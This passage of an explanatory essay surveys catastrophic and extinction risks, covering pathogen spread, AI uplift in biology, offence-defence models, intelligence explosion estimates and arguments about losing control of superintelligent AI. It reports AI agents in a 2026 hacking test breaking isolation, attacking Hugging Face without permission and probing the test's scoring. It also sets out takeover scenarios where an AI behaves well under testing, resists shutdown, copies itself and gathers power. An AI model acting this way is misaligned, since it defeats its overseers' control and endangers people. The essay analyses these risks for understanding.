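|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 480 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 56 million |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 360,000 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 2,400 |

Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, typically has an R₀ of about 15. If a disease spread like measles and killed everyone it infected, chance alone would spare only a few thousand people, scattered across the planet. Any confidence that humanity would survive must therefore rest on factors the model omits.

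No known disease combines the contagiousness of measles with near-certain death. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but it hardly ever passes between people. People who quickly die or become bedridden have less time to infect others, although this helps little if they are infectious long before they feel ill, as people with HIV can be. People also differ genetically in how they respond to infection, so some may resist a disease that kills most others. The virus that the Australian government released in 1950 to control rabbits at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but rabbits are still common in Australia. Even if a disease infected everyone and killed 99.9% of them, about 8 million people would survive.

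People do not mix at random. Some live on remote islands or at polar research stations, and some spend months at sea. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa closed itself to outside ships and recorded no influenza deaths, while nearby Western Samoa lost roughly a fifth of its population. A much deadlier pandemic would give people a stronger reason to isolate themselves, and the last places to be infected would have the most warning.

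Survival is likely for these reasons, but not guaranteed. An attacker could plan around the defences, which a natural disease cannot do. Survivors might also be too few or too scattered to recover, and the collapse of farming, medicine and trade would kill many people whom the disease had missed. A skin fungus has wiped out many amphibian species, partly because it can live on other species that tolerate it. A human pathogen that persisted in animals could likewise infect people as they came out of isolation, though it would still threaten only humanity and not the biosphere.

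### Does AI make these weapons easier to build?

AI systems could enable more people to make known pathogens, and could help skilled people design worse ones. Making known pathogens easier to produce mainly increases the risk of mass casualties, while the risk of extinction depends more on the design of new ones, because no known pathogen seems able to kill everyone.

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Doctors use this virus to carry genes into patients' cells. Half of the participants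 could use the internet without AI. The others could also use the leading chatbots of the time, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

The main result showed no significant difference between the groups. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

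Part of the difficulty was that the chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Experts and forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

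In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants didn't have to get past the checks many DNA suppliers make on orders. The tasks were also separate, and participants never had to combine them into one project. The trial gives some reassurance about beginners using mid-2025 chatbots, but it did not test whether AI could help an expert.

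Work on AI-designed viruses is more relevant to experts. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models trained on genetic sequences to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, and some of the designs worked when they built them. This is still a long way from designing a virus that could cause a pandemic. Bacteriophages cannot infect people, and the developers had left viruses of humans, other animals and plants out of the models' original training data. These phages also have very small genomes, and researchers can quickly test many designs on a dish of bacteria. There is no comparably safe and easy way to test how well a new virus would spread between people.

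AI developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection against biological misuse. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies, one threshold was roughly whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. A higher one covered help for more capable users, such as state weapons programmes or experts developing new threats. That year, each company applied the protections for the lower threshold to a new model because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. These thresholds concern help with weapons that could cause mass casualties, so a model could cross one without being able to help anyone cause human extinction.

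## Why might the power to destroy arrive before the power to protect?

An engineered virus or a swarm of replicators would be much less dangerous if a good defence existed before anyone could release it. But the defence may take longer to develop, because it has to work everywhere, while an attack only has to work once, in a place the attacker chooses. Dangerous knowledge also spreads quickly. The Australian scientists who made the deadlier mousepox virus soon published their results, and in 2002 Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain such findings, however dangerous they were.

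Bostrom expects a period of vulnerability that begins when someone discovers an easy way to do enormous harm. It ends when protection becomes affordable, or when civilisation declines so far that nobody can make the weapon any more. If protection is impossible, the period may never end.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

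His main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet only by telling them why, which would have spread the secret further. Physicists abroad would also have discovered it independently, and governments could not have removed all the world's glass and metal.

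Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom therefore considers more surveillance and stronger global governance the most serious candidates for a remedy.

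He describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups, as with the glass-and-battery bomb.
- **Type 2a:** Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction. If missile submarines were easy to track and launches hard to detect, a nuclear power could strike first and escape retaliation, so each side would have reason to fear waiting.
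- **Type 2b:** Many people each do a little damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm the Earth by 15 or 20 °C.
- **Type 0:** A technology carries a hidden risk that nobody intends to take. A physics experiment might, for example, start converting the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical form of nuclear matter.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15% is about 1.2 billion people. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention ever threatened humanity with extinction. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is also hard to test. A long run of survivable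 inventions is some evidence that black balls are rare, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because later inventions tend to be more powerful.

### Could a bomb have ignited the atmosphere?

The best-known case of a hidden risk comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Edward Teller raised the fear at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Emil Konopinski showed that this could not happen. Enrico Fermi still took joking bets on the end of the world a few hours before Trinity, the first bomb test, in July 1945.

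The calculation compares how fast heated air gains and loses energy. In very hot air, nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse, which releases energy. Hot electrons also radiate energy, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The physicists assumed that nitrogen reacts very readily, and still found that the losses were greater. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, from Inside Science, quotes a 1946 report on the calculations, which concluded that no self-sustaining chain of reactions was likely "whatever the temperature" of the heated air. The report, which came after the first atomic bombs had exploded, still called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

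In 1954 American physicists got a different calculation wrong. They predicted that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would release energy equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT, and certainly no more than 8 million. It released 15 million, because a form of lithium they had expected to add nothing added more than the form they were relying on. Bostrom thinks we may be lucky that they made the mistake here and not in the calculation about igniting the atmosphere. The Bravo error shows that expert calculations about new physical conditions can be badly wrong, though the comparison is a little unfair, since the Bravo figure was a best estimate while the ignition calculation used pessimistic assumptions throughout.

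The possibility of error can matter more than the calculated risk:

total risk = (chance the analysis is sound × risk if sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If one such analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the risk in those cases is 1%, the total risk is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

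Rivalry can make people accept a catastrophic risk they know about. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed another ten years to settle the matter. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first.

### Why does wider access add attackers?

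The first person to make a weapon has to solve problems whose solutions later makers can look up. Equipment also becomes cheaper and easier to use, so a technique that once required a national laboratory may become possible in a university department and eventually a small company. As more people become able to use the technique, the number who would misuse it grows, even if their proportion stays the same.

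In an extreme version of this trend, Philippe van Nedervelde, a Belgian reserve officer trained in defence against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, suggested in an interview for Gizmodo's *Yes, One Person Could Actually Destroy the World* that by about 2040 four mediocre nanotechnology engineers might build a weapon of mass destruction in four months with off-the-shelf equipment. This is speculation, since nobody has yet built the equipment. Technologies also become accessible at different speeds, and in the same article the writer James Barrat doubted that an individual or small team could create a dangerously powerful AI, because he thought the work was closer in scale to the Manhattan Project.

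A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom compares two weapons, either of which five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon is a bulky nuclear bomb with a small yield, most cities would probably survive. If it is a germ that can kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

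We can see the effect of numbers with a simple model. Suppose that *N* actors are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that humanity gets through *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*Nt*) ≈ e^(−*pNt*)

Suppose an actor has a probability *p* of 1 in 100,000 of wanting to cause a catastrophe, trying to, and succeeding despite any defences. This figure is only illustrative.

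| Capable actors | Risk of catastrophe in a year | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.005% |

When the number of actors with access doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the yearly risk roughly doubles, but the chance of surviving the century is squared, falling from about 37% to 14%. If the number of actors started at 1,000 and doubled every ten years, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving the first 30 years.

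Protection can have an equally large effect in the other direction. If the number with access stayed at 1,000 but better defences halved *p* every ten years, the chance of surviving the century would be 82%, and it would hardly fall after that. So humanity can survive a period of vulnerability if protection keeps improving and access does not grow just as fast.

### Are the actors really independent?

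The 37% figure assumes that each actor's chance of success is independent of the others'. This is doubtful, because everyone faces the same laws of nature. Suppose there is an even chance that the weapon cannot work at all, and an even chance that it works and *p* is twice as high as we assumed. The average risk per actor and the first-year risk of about 1% stay the same. But the chance of surviving a century rises from 37% to 57%, because in half the cases nobody can ever succeed.

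Imitation could raise the risk further. Bostrom points out that after one attack with an easily made nuclear bomb, people everywhere would have the idea. An attack that killed everyone would leave no imitators, but a failed or limited one could inspire more effective attacks. It could also frighten governments into tighter controls, which would lower the risk from every actor. The model shows why the number of actors matters, but its percentages are not forecasts.

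### Who would want to kill everyone?

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would press a "doomsday button" if every person on Earth had one. Anyone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die. That excludes most states and political terrorists. Torres argues that North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change humanity, not destroy it, and that even suicide bombers usually die for a group they hope will survive.

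Some people might still press the button. Torres considers individuals with private grudges, ecoterrorists and believers in an approaching apocalypse, and thinks the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school shooting plausibly would have pressed it. No one can know this, and a button is much easier to use than a real weapon. Making a weapon could take months of skilled, secret work, and anyone who needs help has to find others who want the same thing. The Columbine attackers' propane bombs, which might have killed hundreds of people in the cafeteria, failed to explode.

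Larger groups have failed too. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but used a strain too weak to cause disease, and nobody died. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the city's subway. Al-Qaeda also sought biological and nuclear weapons, but as far as anyone knows, only states have ever possessed nuclear weapons. This record is good evidence that money and determination were not enough with the tools of the time. It is weaker evidence about groups with better technology, because that technology might remove the obstacles that stopped Aum Shinrikyo.

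Few people want extinction, but someone could still cause it by accident. Torres thinks that far more people could cause an existential catastrophe by mistake than would cause one on purpose. For some technologies, then, the number of capable actors should include every well-meaning laboratory. Extortion, revenge or a war between states could also cause devastation in Bostrom's sense, even if nobody wanted extinction.

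### Could defence catch up?

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) give a more hopeful argument. They asked how greater investment by both sides changes the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm.

One of their models concerns flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it. If a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them at random while the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to have

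*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the model gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, extra effort on both sides helps the defender. AI tools that search for flaws would act much like extra effort on both sides. If both sides used similar tools, they would also tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender further.

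Similarly, a small army defending a border leaves gaps that an attacker can break through, while a large enough one can hold the whole line. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever a defender can stop attacks along any one route by covering it fully, and can eventually cover every route.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. Suppose that an interceptor stops its target 90% of the time and that the defender fires as many interceptors as the attacker fires missiles. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, one gets through, but if it fires 1,000, 100 get through. Defenders could not simply keep adding interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

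In the models where defence eventually wins, offence gains first, so this work describes a period of vulnerability and gives a reason to expect it to end. The models also imply a demanding standard for defence against weapons that need to succeed only once. In the software example, a defender who finds 99% of the flaws still leaves an equally active attacker with about ten to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks and various forms of terrorism to future work.

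### Which features of a technology decide?

Bostrom's pessimism fits some technologies better than others. Governments can watch for the scarce materials that a nuclear bomb requires, but a virus or a replicator needs nothing so scarce. The harm from a single successful attack also matters. Defenders can survive many software break-ins and learn from each, but they may not get a second chance against a germ that kills billions.

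Attackers can also choose a route that existing defenses don't cover. A vaccine works against one disease or a few related ones, so an attacker can design around it, while clean indoor air would help against almost any airborne germ. A fast-moving threat like gray dust might also leave defenders only a few hours to act.

People have lived for decades with nuclear weapons despite having no reliable defense against them. Only nine states have these weapons, and they hold back from using them partly because they fear retaliation. That fear would not deter an attacker who wanted to die or prevent a laboratory accident.

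## How could the singularity itself cause the catastrophe?

None of the dangers described so far requires greater-than-human intelligence. The singularity would add two more, either of which could happen without the other. People might lose control of a superintelligence, which would then use the Earth for its own purposes. Or AI might do whatever people asked, and help them invent so quickly that new weapons arrived faster than governments could respond.

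### From a wrong goal to extinction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn about losing control of AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, at least for a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

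Their argument starts with how developers make AI. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers in a modern system until it does well at its tasks. Developers don't write the system's goals into it, and they can't read its goals by looking at the numbers. A system has a "goal" in this sense if it keeps steering towards some outcome and finds ways around obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. Training on hard tasks rewards this behaviour.

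Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that these goals will differ from the intended ones, because many different goals produce the same behaviour during training and lead to different behaviour only later. They compare this with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. This left people with a taste for sweetness, and they later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Similarly, an AI might come to want something that accompanied user satisfaction during training, and later find a way to get more of it without the users.

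Almost any goal would give the AI reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off or retraining it. It would also have a reason to behave well while people could still do either, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it looks.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how such an AI would win. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing even though they can't predict its moves. But an AI with network access could copy itself to other computers, earn or steal money, and pay or trick people into doing physical work until it had machines of its own. It might then kill people deliberately, since people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. Or people might die because it was using up the resources they need to survive.

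Yudkowsky and Soares worry that there may be only one chance to get alignment right, though they do not think it is impossible, as Adler points out in a review of their book. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

The argument depends on five claims: developers cannot choose an AI's goals precisely, the goals will be wrong, the AI will seek power, it will succeed, and its success will kill everyone. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 59% chance. At 70% each, it would have a 17% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident in the conclusion because they think every claim is close to certain.

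The claim that the goals will be badly wrong seems the most doubtful. Today's chatbots have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and usually do what people mean. Developers can also inspect and correct a system during training, which natural selection could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that today's chatbots are too weak to take over, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system that could take over would behave. A reviewer for Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven because it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

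### Why would the biosphere go too?

An AI could destroy living things without disliking them. People have wiped out many species by farming or building on their habitat, mostly without wishing them harm.

Some rough arithmetic shows how this could happen to the whole biosphere. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. If solar panels with 20% efficiency covered all the land on Earth, they would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times as much. Machines that started at humanity's current energy use and doubled it every year would need all of that power in a little over eight years, leaving no sunlit land for forests or farms.

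Fusion reactors would take up less land, but nearly all the energy they produced would end up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines released the same amount of heat, the T⁴ rule that limits Freitas's replicators would raise the average surface temperature, in kelvins, by a factor of 2^(1/4), from about 15 °C to about 69 °C. This ignores the extra water vapour in the air, which would add to the warming. At one doubling a year, the machines would reach this point in under 13 years. Human energy use growing at 2% a year would take more than four centuries, which would give people plenty of time to stop.

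A superintelligence might use up the Earth even though space contains far more resources, because the Earth is where it would start and where its first factories and mines would be. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the AI would lose very little in the long run by leaving it alone. Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that this is not enough reason to expect it to do so, just as someone with $170 billion will not give you $77, roughly the same fraction, merely because he can afford to.

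Yudkowsky is right that an AI would not spare humanity merely because doing so would take few of its resources. But if it would take so few, an AI with even a slight concern for living things might do it. Nobody knows whether training would leave an AI with such a concern, or whether people would like how the AI acted on it.

### A century of invention in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect serious dangers even if people keep control of AI. They argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Forethought's short version of the paper says that the amount of thinking AI systems do, which it calls "cognitive labour", is growing more than twentyfold a year. If that growth continued, AI that did as much research as all human scientists combined would be doing 400 times as much two years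 later.

A 400-fold increase in research effort would speed up progress by less than 400 times, because the AI systems would often duplicate each other's work or have to wait for experiments. If the speed of progress rises with only the 0.4th power of research effort, so that doubling the effort makes progress 32% faster, a 400-fold increase would still make it 11 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's progress in a decade is likely even without a feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

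If the last century had run ten times faster, the time from the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 to the first atomic bomb test in July 1945 would have been eight months. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature 23 years after the first test. If diplomats had worked at their usual speed while technology moved ten times faster, 230 years' worth of invention would have taken place in those 23 years.

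Speed alone does not create the danger. If everything moved ten times faster, the same events would happen in the same order, and each period of vulnerability would be shorter. The trouble comes when defence speeds up less than attack. Suppose that at the normal pace a defence would be ready ten years before the weapon it stops:

| Pace | Defence ready | Weapon arrives | Time without protection |
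|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Year 20 | Year 30 | None |
| Both ten times faster | Year 2 | Year 3 | None |
| Weapon ten times faster, defence twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 3 | 7 years |

The last case is plausible for biology. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the vaccine still has to pass through trials, factories and clinics. An attacker can skip the trials and needs only a small amount of the virus.

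MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rapid succession of "grand challenges" that will force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions. These include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracy sustained by AI, which would count as an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever overthrow it. They also think AI could make collective decisions much better. Governments that used AI to draft rules, check treaties and plan defences might keep up better than the history of nuclear diplomacy suggests, but they would have to adopt it about as quickly as weapon designers did.

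### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

An intelligence explosion would bring both dangers closer. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should prepare for one now. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Clark of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Only thousands of people now research the most advanced AI, but developers can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel. Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. They warn that superintelligent systems might then escape human control for good, and that new dangers might arrive faster than society could adapt.

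Their evidence includes Anthropic's report that, in August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog shows that its median researcher used almost no paid AI coding help in February and about $600 worth a day by late August.

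These figures measure how much AI companies use AI, not how much faster it makes them. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 80%, it would go five times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. The speedup therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks that AI cannot do. Chan and colleagues also accept that hardware limits, hard-to-automate tasks and diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion, as InfoCom reports in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

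Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the feedback loop directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They asked when progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or computer chips. In their model, this happens if

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is how strongly research effort improves algorithms, *b* is how much each gain in AI capability adds to research effort, and *c* is how strongly better algorithms raise capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, is the measure of capability. *a* is estimated at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and *c* at about 6.5. Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

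The best available estimate of *b* is much rougher. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If Claude made no difference to their productivity at the start of that period, *b* is 9% per point. The product is then about 0.6, and it plays much the same role as *r* in Good's argument.

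This is some evidence that no intelligence explosion had begun, but it depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using ten instead of three would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the estimate of 9%. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point, below both thresholds.

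The 9% figure is also an average over a period in which AI became more useful to researchers, so the latest value is probably higher. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". There might also be little warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements can start to compound before anyone sees progress accelerate.

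### Would the feedback loop run out?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth in intelligence could keep accelerating for long. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that a process can go no faster than its slowest part, and that computer hardware will eventually reach physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement in what computers can do, for example in chess.

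Economic evidence supports much of this. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research. The Epoch index also rises by roughly the same amount each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor, which fits Thorstad's point about chess. But AI could add researchers much faster than universities and companies ever have. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, because the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

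A singularity in the mathematical sense means infinite growth in a finite time, which cannot happen in reality. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that even in theory, it requires the time taken to build each generation of AI to keep shrinking towards zero. If the first generation took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, there would be infinitely many generations within two years, compared with only two if every generation took 12 months. Training runs and experiments take time, so the real process would have to slow down at some point.

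A shortage of computing power might stop an intelligence explosion early. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The two versions of their model suggested opposite answers.

Thorstad's objections are strongest against the claim that growth will accelerate almost without limit. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a system capable enough to defeat humanity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's requires only a decade of very fast progress. A burst of growth that ended after a few years could be enough for either argument.

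### What did the Hugging Face break-in show?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although all of them were supposed to be working in isolation. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out.

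This is good evidence for part of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim. The agents treated their confinement as an obstacle, worked together without permission and attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. But the test was about hacking, so the result is weaker evidence about AI systems doing ordinary work. Jackson's objection to calling the break-in proof of a singularity applies here too, because OpenAI stopped the agents. A superintelligence would have to keep its power after people noticed what it was doing.

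In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt. They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and governments adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power. In their view, a system that pursued its goals in absurd or harmful ways would fail at small jobs first, so its owners would not trust it with large ones. Meanwhile, people can use AI to strengthen their defences.

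Slow adoption is a good reason to expect a more gradual transformation than MacAskill and Moorhouse do, but it gives less protection against an accident inside an AI company. OpenAI's researchers took up coding agents within months, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone else has access to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained access that nobody had decided to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI caught the problem while the damage was small, and that developers can learn from such failures. Learning from failures works as long as people can survive every failure and a more capable AI does not learn to hide its own.

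### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

A team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI could deliberately cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a conclusive extinction threat from AI, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. It then tried to disprove this by looking for ways an AI could use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to cause extinction.

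An AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The team thought that even if it fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the blasts, radiation and nuclear winter, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. A single disease would probably leave survivors too, and the team thought a few thousand people might be enough for the species to recover. Several diseases together could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, but the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

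The climate route is more troubling for the biosphere. Warming from carbon dioxide alone would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But factories can make far stronger greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. The RAND team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The heat would also kill many other species, although some microbes would probably survive.

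The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- It would need extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would need to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would need to keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

This suggests that extinction would be much harder to cause than a catastrophe that kills billions. A rogue AI that still depended on human engineers and power stations would destroy itself if it killed people too soon. The study is less reassuring about a superintelligence that had already built its own factories. It could spend as long as it needed killing the last survivors, and it might have weapons that the team did not consider.

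An AI also might not need to intend human extinction to cause it. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable for those that involve firing missiles or releasing germs. But machines could kill everyone while pursuing some other goal, for example by covering the land with solar panels or heating the planet with their reactors.

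## How likely is it, and how good are the estimates?

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Humanity's long survival does put an upper limit on the risk from natural causes, but every estimate of the risk from new technologies is somebody's judgement.

### What does our survival show?

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated the ceiling by assuming that the yearly risk of natural extinction, μ, has stayed roughly constant. The chance of surviving *t* years is then

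e^(−μ*t*)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been one in ten. The risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% a century. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. The geological record fits these limits. For example, an asteroid at least 5 km wide hits the Earth only about once in 6 million years.

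The ceiling covers only dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over that time, so it doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI. The same calculation for the 81 years since the first atomic bombs rules out, at the one-in-ten level, only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35. At that rate humanity would have a 6% chance of surviving a century, so the nuclear record rules out very little, and there is no such record for superintelligence.

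Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the risks from technology are probably greater than natural risks. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest upper bound on natural extinction risk. Both inputs are guesses, but the one-in-a-thousand figure would have to be several times too high for the risk to fall below that bound.

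Survival is also biased evidence, because an extinction leaves nobody to record it. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. If a species always needs 200,000 years to develop science, then all scientists will find that their species has survived at least that long, however dangerous their world is. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, only about one such species in 500 million would last long enough, but only members of those surviving species could estimate the risk.

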